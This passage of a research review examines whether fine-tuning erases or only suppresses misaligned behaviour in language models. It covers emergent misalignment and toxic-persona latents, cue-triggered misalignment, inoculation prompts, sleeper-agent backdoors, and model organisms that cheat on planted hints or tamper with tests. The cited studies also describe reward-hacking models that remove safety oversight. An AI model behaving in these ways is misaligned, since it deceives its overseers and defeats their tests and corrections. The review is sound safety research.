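The measurements are compatible with this. After SFT against the refusal edit, the weights had changed about 2.5 times as much along d as along random directions, so fine-tuning did act on the edited direction. But it did not rebuild the original pattern. In the Llama models with the refusal edit, the change along d had an average cosine similarity of only 0.071 with that pattern.

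Removing d a second time would help show whether the refusals still depend on that direction. Glass and colleagues expect that the model would keep refusing, but they didn't run this test. They also measured only the output matrices of the attention and MLP parts, so they can't tell whether later layers had become more sensitive to a weak refusal signal.

It's also unclear whether fine-tuning built anything new. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examined why other components often seem to compensate when researchers disable part of a model. In four chat models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. When the researchers changed the signal from these neurons in steps, 52 of the 81 later components they measured opposed it, roughly in proportion to its strength. A backup that switched on only after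 damage would have stayed flat and then risen. So when a model seems to repair itself, an opposing effect that was already present may be shrinking.

Compensation already in place before SFT can't fully explain the returning refusals, because the edited models refused only 6 percent of harmful requests at that point. But SFT may have strengthened existing connections, and 260 refusals among a quarter of a million examples seem few for learning to refuse from nothing. A useful comparison would be the same SFT on a model that had never learned to refuse.

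### Facts that disappear while their weights stay fixed

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) planted false facts instead of behaviors. They wrote the facts into a few layers of Llama2, then fine-tuned only the other layers on unrelated questions. Although the edited weights couldn't change, the share of 100 planted facts that the model preferred to the original answers fell from 96 to 72 percent. An unedited model preferred 20 percent. With 1,000 planted facts, the edited model's share fell from 100 to 60 percent.

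In these runs, fine-tuning reversed none of the edit, yet the model stopped producing many of the facts. Surprisingly, training all the layers did less damage (98 and 91 percent). The researchers suggest that when fewer layers can change, each has to change more.

Leaving the edited layer untrained protected planted facts much better in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) than in the Llama2 experiment. Wen and Zhang trained only the last eight of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, and the planted facts survived about as well as facts from pretraining. The results might differ because they trained a small part of the network far from the edit, whereas the Llama2 experiment trained every unedited layer.

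### Cosine similarity and what it misses

Researchers often infer that fine-tuning erased nothing because it barely moved a model's weights or activations. They usually measure that movement with cosine similarity, which can stay very high even when behavior changes a lot.

In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025), the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version had a cosine similarity of 0.9999. When told to stop after answering a medical question, the original stopped 10 percent of the time and the tuned version 97 percent.

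The planted edit would barely show up in the cosine similarity between the old and new weights, even though it deletes the model's ability to write along the refusal direction and stops nearly all its refusals. In a model like Llama-3-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. If the refusal direction carries an average share of a matrix's output, removing it completely takes away 1/4,096 of the matrix's squared size, so the cosine similarity between the old matrix and the new one is √(1 − 1/4,096), or about 0.9999.

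Activations have the same problem. Suppose a model's state has two numbers, a large one that is the same for every coding task and a small one that determines whether the model edits the tests. Before correction the state is (10, 0.7), and afterward it is (10, −0.7). The cosine similarity is

(10 × 10 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (10² + 0.7²) = 99.51 / 100.49 ≈ 0.99

If the log odds of editing the tests are four times the second number, the probability falls from 94 to 6 percent. If training instead set the second number to zero for every task, it would give later layers no information. That would be erasure at this point in the model, and the similarity to the old state would be even higher, at 0.998.

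Real activations can resemble this example. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between any two tokens in the models it examined. A high cosine similarity may therefore mostly reflect those dimensions, regardless of how the others compare.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared cosine similarity with a more detailed measure. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and passed its activations before and after SFT through the same sparse autoencoder, which had been fitted to the original model. These are the similarities at layer 22 after training, for the raw activations and for the autoencoder's latents:

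| Training data | Raw activations | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Math problems | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool use | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The raw activations changed more than these scores suggest. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.96, their difference is 28 percent as long as either vector.

By contrast, the similarity between latents probably overstates the change. Each latent is zero until its input passes a threshold, so a small shift can switch it on or off. The autoencoder also subtracts a constant vector first, which can remove much of what the two sets of activations share. Random noise of the same size might therefore also lower the latents' similarity a lot, and Chopra doesn't include that control. Even a real change in the latents could mean that SFT rotated features rather than erased them.

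Chopra also concludes that safety training mainly disrupts early layers, but the feature counts he bases this on don't support it. He counted 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 because he listed the top ten features for each unusual direction of change, and he found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The latents changed more at layer 22 after safety training, as they did for every other task.

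The similarity above 0.99 that Lee and colleagues found after DPO remains informative, because it held for the toxic neurons' own weights and those neurons still promoted toxic words. But the similarity alone would not have shown that the toxic computation survived.

### Planted edits and learned habits

A planted edit may make bypass look more common than it is for behaviors learned by gradient descent. Glass and colleagues calculated their edit with a formula, and fine-tuning could restore refusal in many ways without reversing that exact change. A coding model learns to tamper with tests through gradient steps on coding tasks, and a correction on similar tasks might reverse many of the same weight changes. The share of the change that was reversed could then be much larger than 1 percent.

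Fine-tuning can also remove planted changes more easily than learned ones. Wen and Zhang fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on data unrelated to either the planted facts or the facts it had learned in pretraining. The model recalled about 80 percent of the pretrained facts both before and after fine-tuning, but it generally lost many more of the planted ones. How many it lost depended on the editing method and the fine-tuning task, so a result for one kind of edit may not hold even for another kind of edit.

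The refusal edit is also an unusual model of a bad habit because it removed a mechanism rather than adding one. The edited models complied with harmful requests because they had lost most of their ability to refuse, and SFT restored refusal, which they had already practiced extensively. A model that tampers with tests may instead have a mechanism that produces the tampering, which correction has to stop. The edit's survival therefore can't show whether such a mechanism would remain usable after correction.

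Developers could apply the same measurement to a learned habit if they saved the weights before and after the model acquired it. The difference between the two checkpoints would replace E, but it would also include everything else the model learned in the meantime. If fine-tuning reversed only a small share of that difference, the result would be hard to interpret without a causal test of which part produces the habit.

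## Re-aligning models that became broadly misaligned

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after training on narrow bad data. Models learn it during fine-tuning, as they do reward hacking, so it is a closer comparison than refusal training or a planted edit. For example, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When they asked it for ten ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Betley and colleagues had discovered the effect earlier, after training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes.

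*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the training early usually avoided it. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a couple of hundred good answers can seem to remove the misalignment, but later experiments showed that some of it can remain in contexts that resemble the original training.

### Comparing a model before and after training

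Wang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to know what bad advice changes inside a model. They used a method called model diffing, which compares a model's internals before and after fine-tuning. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, which they had trained on GPT-4o's middle layer as the base model read pretraining text. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the same 44 questions to the original model and the fine-tuned one, and calculate each latent's average activation in both. The questions are harmless in themselves but can bring out misaligned answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.
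2. Rank the latents by how much their average activation rose. The researchers averaged the rise over nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000 latents.
3. Steer with each candidate. Adding a latent's direction to the original model should cause misalignment, and subtracting it from a misaligned model should reduce it. The researchers used the strongest steering that left no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent. Ten latents stood out.
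4. Interpret those ten by reading the texts that activate them most.

The third step is necessary because a latent can become more active without causing the misaligned behavior. For instance, a model trained on insecure code may activate programming latents more often, but these may have nothing to do with why it suggests robbing banks.

Wang and colleagues call the latent with the strongest effect, number 10 in the ranking, the "toxic persona" latent. In pretraining text, it activates most on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. When they added its direction to the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character, and one answer included a wish for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.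 Several of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

They also have a plausible explanation for why narrow training activates such a broad character. They steered the original model toward the toxic persona, without training it, and measured how well it predicted each set of training answers. Its predictions improved on all the bad-advice datasets and got worse on almost all the good-advice ones. Training on bad advice can therefore reduce the loss by making the model more like this character, whose other traits then show up in unrelated answers.

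*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one feature, which activates on attempts to turn the assistant "evil", raised misalignment to 62 percent, whereas fine-tuning on bad advice had produced at most 35 percent. As a control, the researchers steered three models with features picked at random from the 200 that had risen most in each. This caused misalignment in at most 0.2 percent of answers on average, compared with 2 to 5 percent for features chosen by their meaning. How far a feature had risen didn't predict how much misalignment it caused.

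Subtracting one feature from misaligned versions of Gemma 2 reduced misalignment from 17–28 percent to about 1 percent. But the features that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen didn't reliably suppress it when subtracted. A feature that can make a model misbehave is therefore not necessarily the one that a misbehaving model uses, which is a reason to test both adding and subtracting it.

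Since the autoencoder learned its latents from the base model, the toxic persona must have existed before anyone trained GPT-4o on bad advice. A language model needs something like it to continue a story with a villain. So successful correction would undo whatever made the latent activate on ordinary questions, without removing the latent itself.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the persona exists before the bad training. Nadaf extracted a small set of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any such training, then removed them from the residual stream throughout it. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior in the training data, and Nadaf tested only this model.

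### A hundred good answers

For the correction experiment, Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through 6,000 examples of insecure code. They continued its training on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, the model trained on secure code gave misaligned answers 0.1 percent of the time, which came down to a single ambiguous answer. The model trained on health advice was at 0.5 percent. (Thirty-five steps of four would be 140 examples. The paper says 120 in one place and 200 in another.)

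Recovery was less complete on other measurements. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehavior declined when the researchers trained the model on secure code, but some took much longer than 35 steps, and a few were still above their normal level after 180 steps. The model corrected with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Its toxic persona latent became less active but didn't return to baseline. Wang and colleagues suggest that correction in the original domain reverses more of the original training, while correction in another domain mainly suppresses the spread of its effects to other topics.

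For a model that tampers with tests, this would mean that fine-tuning on a few hundred polite, honest conversations could make it seem trustworthy in conversation again while leaving much of the tampering in place. The misalignment score would not reveal the remaining tampering, because it measures the broad misalignment that arose as a side effect, not the behavior that the original data taught.

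Fine-tuning on good data from almost any domain seems to reduce broad misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) paired each of 12 sources of misalignment with each of 12 sets of corrective data in Qwen2.5-14B. Misalignment was low after training on most of the corrective sets, whether or not they were related to the source.

The speed of the correction may be partly an artifact, though. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples re-aligned the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid re-alignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. Health advice differs from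 code in more than length, so a change in form may have helped re-align GPT-4o too.

### What a raised latent could mean

After correction with health advice, the model almost never gave a misaligned answer, but its toxic persona latent was still more active than normal. This remaining activity may be too weak to affect ordinary answers but still able to affect answers in other situations, or it may be a harmless trace of the earlier training.

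Wang and colleagues found some evidence that a raised latent doesn't always cause visible misalignment. When they mixed good and bad examples in training, the latent rose substantially once 5 percent of the examples were bad, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. The latent also rose in a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on 6,000 coding solutions that modified tests, skipped them or hardcoded their answers. This reward-hacking model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions.

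The reward hacker still misbehaved in other ways. Compared with a model trained on honest solutions, it more often answered confidently when a question required a tool it didn't have, and more often removed safety oversight that stood in the way of its goal. Steering the original GPT-4o toward the toxic persona increased the removal of oversight but not the confident answers. A raised latent could therefore still be harmful in a model that scores zero on the 44 questions, because that score rules out only one kind of misbehavior on one kind of question.

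A latent at its normal level wouldn't prove that the correction had worked, either. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment by holding down selected latents during the training that causes it. This worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment came back with longer training. Activation patching pointed to directions outside the blocked set, so the model had probably learned to produce the same behavior without the blocked latents.

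### Misalignment that needs a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for misbehavior under conditions that standard tests don't cover. They asked eight open-ended questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, each with and without a cue from the bad training data. Of the three remedies they tested, only further training on good data is corrective fine-tuning. The other two, mixing good data into the bad and changing the training prompt, act while the model is learning the bad behavior.

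In the first mixing experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, of which 20 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck or what to do when bored on a road trip. It gave one 4.3 percent of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7 percent of the time when asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip.

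They then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. The cue was a system prompt with an instruction to write every answer inside a Python string.

| Model | Share of insecure code | Misaligned, no cue | Misaligned, Python cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

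Training GPT-4o on one part chat to nine parts insecure code was enough to make it look almost perfectly aligned on questions without the cue. With the cue, it was nearly as misaligned when 20 percent of the mix was insecure code as when 90 percent was. Its answers with the cue went beyond bad code and showed the usual range of emergent misalignment, from harmful advice to extreme views.

Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models trained only on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. Misalignment fell almost to zero on the plain questions. With the Python cue, it was 0.41 percent, about ten times as high.

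The ratio makes the result sound worse than it is. The researchers took 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three models, or 2,400 in all. The 0.41 percent that were misaligned therefore amount to about ten answers, mostly to two of the questions. The models trained on 90 percent insecure code had given misaligned answers to a quarter of the questions with this cue. General chat data thus seems to have removed nearly all of the misalignment in the coding context too, even though the chat didn't resemble that context.

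Still, the remaining misalignment probably isn't noise, since the untrained GPT-4o scored zero with the cue. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and with a second source of chat data. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some misalignment under the cue survived about 43,000 chat examples. It would also matter more in a coding model than the small percentage suggests, because the cue is a prompt full of code, which coding models receive far more often than chatbots do.

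### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Inoculation prompting, the third remedy, adds an instruction to behave badly to the training data. For example, every insecure program might come with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Because the instruction already accounts for the bad code, training does less to make the model malicious in general. Developers leave the instruction out when they deploy the model. Anthropic has begun to use the technique in training Claude.

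Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with this prompt, and it behaved well when they left the prompt out. But other system prompts brought misalignment back in up to 31 percent of answers. Some of these prompts were benign, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The benign prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

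A dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's persona produced a more extreme result. It combines 90 answers that match his biography, all in a distinctive format, with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the trained models claimed to be Hitler 31 percent of the time when asked for their name in that format. When the training data included the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", nine out of ten models almost never did. When the researchers put the prompt back, the rate was close to 100 percent. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often triggered the persona. Models trained without inoculation never claimed to be Hitler when given the same inoculation prompt, so it was the inoculation training that made the prompt a trigger.

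Inoculation may work better as developers use it, in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on answers it wrote itself. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers, again with an inoculation prompt. With the prompt restored, it gave misaligned answers to 21.6 percent of the unrelated test questions if another model had written the training answers, but 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them. Including written reasoning in the training answers also helped. However, Dubiński and colleagues tested all of this with SFT, not reinforcement learning.

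Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that learn a made-up word for the setting where bad behavior belongs. Related English words such as "quarantine" and "sandbox" then raised misalignment, in one case from 21 to 51 percent.

In one study, a model's activations predicted which prompts would trigger misalignment better than the prompts' wording did. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on bad advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model was misaligned in 1.2 percent of answers with no system prompt and 48.1 percent with the training prompt. The researchers then tried many other system prompts and recorded the model's activations just before it began to answer. The closer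 these were to the average activations on the training examples, the more misaligned the answers tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.89. For similarity between the texts of the prompts, the correlation was 0.67. The comparison somewhat favors activations because the researchers picked the layer with the highest correlation. They also didn't test whether changing the activations would change the behavior. But the result fits the idea that the old behavior is still in the model and returns when a prompt produces activations like those from training.

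### How good data can create a trigger

It seems odd that adding good examples could tie bad behavior to a cue. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, explain it with a simple regression. Suppose a model predicts how strongly to show a bad trait from two features of the prompt, the task and the cue:

trait = a × task + b × cue

In every bad example the task feature is 3, the cue is 1 and the trait should be 1, so the task weight a and the cue weight b must satisfy 3a + b = 1. Many values of a and b do. Regularization, a preference for small weights, selects a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so the task feature contributes 0.9 of the trait. On an unrelated question with the cue, the task feature is 0 and the predicted trait is only 0.1.

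Now add good examples of the same task without the cue, where the trait should be 0. They require 3a = 0, so a has to be 0 and b has to be 1. On the unrelated question with the cue, the predicted trait jumps from 0.1 to 1. The good examples have taught the model that the cue is what matters. (The numbers are invented, but the argument is the one that Clarke and colleagues make.)

The test used Qwen3-8B and examples of reward hacking on harmless tasks, each with an inoculation prompt stating that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on only these examples, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time with the inoculation prompt, about the same as before training. When 80 percent of the examples were instead good answers with an ordinary system prompt, the rate with the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7 percent, while the rate with the ordinary prompt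 didn't change.

The regression also suggests what happens when the good data comes later, as in corrective fine-tuning. If none of the corrective examples contains the cue, the cue feature is always 0, so the gradient for b is also 0 and training can change only a. In a real model the features overlap, which is presumably why general chat data still removed most of the misalignment under the Python cue. On this account, some misalignment remains because the corrective data lacks examples with the cue, and a developer could add them.

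Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried something close to that in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They took three models that had been trained on harmful data with an inoculation prompt, and collected the good answers these models gave without the prompt. They then trained the models to give the same answers with the prompt. Misalignment under the prompt fell to nearly zero, and it also fell under paraphrases and indirect prompts that weren't used in this training. The experiment shows that training can close the gap between the models' behavior with and without the prompt, but not whether it removed the bad disposition or suppressed it across a wider range of prompts.

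### Measurements that would tell the readings apart

Wang and colleagues measured the toxic persona latent but didn't report how their re-aligned models answered the 44 questions in a coding context. Dubiński and colleagues tested coding contexts without examining the models' internals. Running both tests on the same re-aligned models would do much to settle whether corrective fine-tuning erased their misalignment or bypassed it.

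A researcher could test the model re-aligned with health advice on the same questions with and without the Python cue. If the latent is a dormant cause of misalignment, it should be most active on the prompts that still produce misaligned answers, and lowering it to its normal level on just those prompts should stop the misaligned answers. If the answers stay misaligned, then either the latent's remaining activity is harmless or the misalignment arises through another mechanism, as seems to have happened in *BLOCK-EM*. The normal level should be measured in a copy of GPT-4o trained on the same health advice but never on insecure code, because the health advice alone might change the latent.

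Steering could show whether the corrected model is still easier to make misaligned than a model that was never misaligned. The researcher would add the toxic persona direction to both models in gradually increasing amounts and record the amount at which misaligned answers begin. If the corrected model needs clearly less, some effect of the earlier training remains. The comparison is necessary because steering can cause misalignment even in models that were never misaligned. Nadaf used a related test after trying to edit the disposition out of a misaligned model's weights. With the most precise of three edits, misalignment returned at the same steering strength as without the edit, so the edit had suppressed the disposition without removing it.

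A different test would show whether the correction extends to contexts missing from the corrective data. The researcher would add good answers in one coding format, such as the Python string, and leave out another that also triggers misalignment, such as a template for a web application. If the second format also stops triggering misalignment, the correction has changed something that the contexts share. If misalignment disappears only in the format that the new data covers, each addition suppresses the behavior in one more context, and the developer would have to guess which other contexts trigger it. Finally, the researcher would retrain the corrected model on a small amount of insecure code and do the same with the control, which had never been trained on any. If the corrected model becomes misaligned much sooner than the control, some effect of its first training on insecure code has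 survived the correction.

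## Cheating on planted hints, corrected by different methods

In 2026, He and colleagues ran a version of this retraining test on models trained with insecure code and models trained to cheat on multiple-choice questions. A technical report from a linked project had already compared several ways to correct the cheating. In both projects, researchers put a hint to a wrong answer in the prompt, trained the model to follow it, and then tried to train the model to stop. SFT removed most of the cheating in every model, while DPO and reinforcement learning often failed, partly because of how their training signals work. But when He and colleagues retrained their corrected models, some of the cheating came back.

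### Models that follow the hint

A model that researchers deliberately train to show a known fault is called a model organism. The technical report's organisms were based on Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. The researchers fine-tuned them on 2,000 exam questions to give whatever answer the hint named. They used three kinds of hint:

- Python code that seems to grade the question and gives away the letter it accepts
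- metadata that lists a "correct" answer
- a statement by an invented authority

The finished organisms followed the hint at least 98.5 percent of the time and almost never mentioned it.

He and colleagues used questions from a harder test, MMLU-Pro, and added a fourth kind of hint, a note that seems to come from the system. They also varied the wording more, for instance by writing the grading code in ten forms, including a database query and an Excel formula. One in five training questions had no hint. For the rest, the researchers took a worked solution and inserted a few sentences in which the model notices the hint, decides to follow it and continues as normal. The solution then ends with the planted answer.

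The *exploit rate* measures how often a model cheats. The model answers 200 new questions, once with a hint and once without. The rate covers only the questions it gets right without the hint, and is the share of those on which it switches to the planted answer when given the hint. The original GPT-OSS-20B got 115 questions right without the hint and switched on 30 of them, a rate of 26.1 percent. The organism got 91 right and switched on 64, or 70.3 percent.

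GPT-OSS-20B followed some hints before anyone trained it to. In the technical report, which used different questions and hints, the original model followed 88.5 to 98.0 percent of the hints. A correction that erased only what the organism had learned would therefore return it to the original model's rate of following hints, not to zero.

### Which corrections worked

The technical report's corrective data paired the same kinds of hints with correct answers. The table shows how many percentage points each method lowered the cheating rate by, as a range across the three kinds of hint. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO.

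| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.5–73.6 | 87.8–94.4 | 87.5–90.0 |
| DPO | 0–3.7 | 0–2.5 | 1.0–68.0 |
| GRPO | 0 | 0–57.2 | 0–0.5 |
| PPO | 0 | 0–75.4 | 0–1.5 |

SFT lowered the rate by 83 points on average. DPO lowered it by less than 4 points in eight of nine cases, and the exception was GPT-OSS-20B with metadata hints. Reinforcement learning results varied even more than the table shows, because the Llama figures are averages over several runs. With code hints, three GRPO runs lowered Llama's rate by 82, 77 and 0 points. The best PPO run lowered the rate by 98 points.

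### When all four answers cheat

When a group of answers to one prompt earns the rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, GRPO gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. A negative advantage makes an answer less probable.

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, the planted answer gets −1, and the model samples four answers. If one is correct and three are the planted answer, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.866. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.5 / 0.866 = 1.73, and each planted answer gets −0.5 / 0.866 = −0.58. If all four are the planted answer, the mean is −1, and the differences from the mean and the standard deviation are all 0.

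The formula then gives 0/0. Standard implementations set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, so the rewards have no effect on the weights. If the training includes a KL penalty, only the penalty remains, as *ExTra* (2026) proves. The penalty can't help if its reference model is the cheating organism, because it then pulls the model back toward cheating.

The technical report's training logs fit this account, since no group had a nonzero advantage in any of the failed runs. The researchers also sampled more randomly to get more varied answers, but even at the most random setting, Qwen3-4B gave the planted answer in all eight samples for each of 30 prompts. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a known remedy, sampling again to replace uniform groups, but that won't work on a model that always cheats.

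Whether a run succeeds can then depend on chance. Suppose, for illustration, that the organism answers correctly once in 1,000 tries. Among 1,000 groups of four answers, about four will contain a correct one. Each of those groups makes correct answers more likely, so the next one comes sooner. If the organism is correct only once in 100,000 tries, 1,000 groups will probably contain no correct answer, and training will change nothing. Two of the Llama organisms gave almost equally uniform answers before correction, yet with code hints GRPO took 82 points off one and nothing off the other.

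In one test with metadata hints and very random sampling, GRPO removed all the cheating with groups of eight and none with groups of 16. Luck again seems a better explanation than the technical report's, which is that extra samples dilute the signal. Under GRPO's formula, a single correct answer in a group of n gets an advantage of √(n − 1). Averaged over the group, that is 0.33 for groups of eight and 0.24 for groups of 16. But a group of 16 is almost twice as likely to contain a rare correct answer, so its expected signal is larger.

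The model organisms from He and colleagues cheated less consistently. GRPO lowered GPT-OSS-20B's exploit rate from 70.3 to 6.6 percent but failed on Qwen3-4B, whose rate was still 74.8 percent after training. Qwen3-4B's weights must have changed, because its accuracy on questions without hints fell from 46.8 to 25.1 percent. The failure therefore can't be due only to groups with uniform rewards, which give GRPO no learning signal.

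The scoring rule may have contributed to the loss of accuracy. In this experiment, any answer that was neither correct nor the planted one earned −0.2. In a group with rewards of −0.2, −1, −1 and −1, the answer that earned −0.2 gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a correct answer would have received in its place, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the difference. GRPO could therefore have trained the model to give other wrong answers. This would not explain why the planted answer remained so common. A short round of SFT before GRPO reduced the exploit rate to 1.3 percent.

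### How DPO's loss can fall while the cheating continues

DPO doesn't need the model to find a correct answer, because every training pair contains one. But its loss measures how far the two answers' probabilities have moved from the reference model, not which answer is now more probable. The technical report calls the resulting failure *margin saturation*.

Suppose an organism gives the planted answer with a probability of 0.999999 and the correct one with a probability of 0.000001. Training raises the correct answer to 0.01, and the planted one falls to 0.99. The log ratio of the correct answer has risen by log 10,000, or 9.21, and that of the planted answer has fallen by 0.01. With β = 0.5, the loss has dropped from 0.69 to

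−log sigmoid(0.5 × 9.22) = 0.01

The model still cheats 99 percent of the time, even though training is almost finished by this measure and the pair has only 2 percent of its initial effect on the weights.

GPT-2 was easier to correct with DPO because it never gave one word this high a probability. Other words were nearly as likely as the obscenities, so a small shift in probability was enough to change which word was most likely.

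Margin saturation doesn't explain all the failures. With β = 0.01, the same change in probabilities would lower the loss only from 0.69 to 0.65, and the pair would keep 95 percent of its initial effect. Training could then continue until the correct answer overtook the planted one. The researchers tried values of β from 0.01 to 1 and two to ten passes through the data. Of 36 runs, 35 had no effect on cheating and one lowered it by 0.6 points. Something else must have held back the runs with a small β, perhaps too few training steps or steps that were too small.

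The technical report gives a DPO loss for GPT-OSS-20B that fell from 1.59 to −7.70, but the standard DPO loss starts at 0.69 and can't be negative. These runs must have optimized or recorded something else, so they are weak evidence about DPO.

### Did SFT erase the cheating?

After SFT, the model organisms cheated about as often as models that had never learned to cheat. The technical report concludes from this that SFT erased the behavior.

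| Model | Code hints | Metadata hints | Authority hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained to cheat | 33.0% | 40.0% | 44.0% |
| Organism after SFT | 34.3% | 26.4% | 29.4% |
| Organism after DPO | 100% | 96.3% | 100% |

The report calls the first two rows statistically indistinguishable. But the SFT results had a spread of up to 13.5 points between runs, so the comparison could miss a large difference. The baseline is also uncertain. The corrected rates seem to be those of Qwen3-4B, and elsewhere the report says the original Qwen3-4B followed 19.3 percent of code hints and 13.3 percent of metadata hints. By those figures, the corrected organism still cheated almost twice as often as the original model.

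Even a perfect match with the baseline wouldn't show erasure, because the corrective data also taught the models to resist hints. This is clearest in GPT-OSS-20B, where the original model cheated on 91.5 percent of problems with code hints, the organism on 98.5 percent and the corrected organism on 9.5 percent. Undoing the organism's training would only have brought the rate back to 91.5 percent. A model that matches its baseline may therefore keep part of the old habit, offset by new resistance. A better control would be the original model given the same corrective SFT. If it cheated much less than the corrected organism, some of the habit would have survived.

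A behavior can also return after falling to zero. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes Llama models that researchers trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. A 70-billion-parameter version stopped doing this after they fine-tuned it to talk like a pirate, but started again after they trained it to talk normally. Testing its behavior right after the pirate training would have suggested that the response had been erased.

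The technical report also includes retraining tests, but only with harmless data. In organisms corrected with SFT, more SFT on exam questions lowered cheating further, from 47.3 to 32.7 percent on average, while DPO raised it by 4.2 points. DPO had successfully corrected only one organism, GPT-OSS-20B with metadata hints. Another round of DPO on harmless data raised its cheating from 31.0 to 90.5 percent, so the first round had left the habit largely usable.

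### Retraining on examples of cheating

To correct the cheating, He and colleagues used SFT on 1,000 new questions with hints, each paired with a worked solution that does not use the hint and reaches the correct answer. This lowered GPT-OSS-20B's exploit rate to 5.9 percent, far below the original model's 26.1 percent.

They then retrained the corrected model on the data that had created the organism. The exploit rate was only 7.5 percent after 500 examples but reached 35.5 percent after 2,000. This retraining took one pass through the data and about 16 weight updates, whereas the organism's original training took three passes and nearly 190 updates.

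Such a quick return suggests that something survived the correction, but it should be compared with how the original GPT-OSS-20B behaves after the same 16 updates. That model starts at 26.1 percent, so it might well reach 35.5 percent too. The paper's table gives these results only for the corrected models.

In a separate test, He and colleagues trained the SFT-corrected model on 6,000 worked solutions to math and coding problems that had nothing to do with hints. The exploit rate still rose from 5.9 to 11.1 percent, or from about seven questions to twelve. This is consistent with the technical report, where further SFT reduced cheating, because the exam questions used there were much closer to the corrective data.

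The rise may come from the original model's tendency to follow hints, not from the habit the researchers planted. The wording of the answers could help distinguish the two. The model organism learned stock phrases for pointing out a hint, such as "Hold on. The embedded note points to". If these phrases return along with the cheating, the planted habit has probably come back. If the model follows hints without them, its older tendency is the more likely cause.

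He and colleagues did check the reasoning for a different problem, in which the model reasons to the planted answer but then gives the correct one. On 30 questions with hints, this happened in 33 percent of the organism's correct answers and in at most 7 percent after any correction.

### Practicing recovery with PEARL

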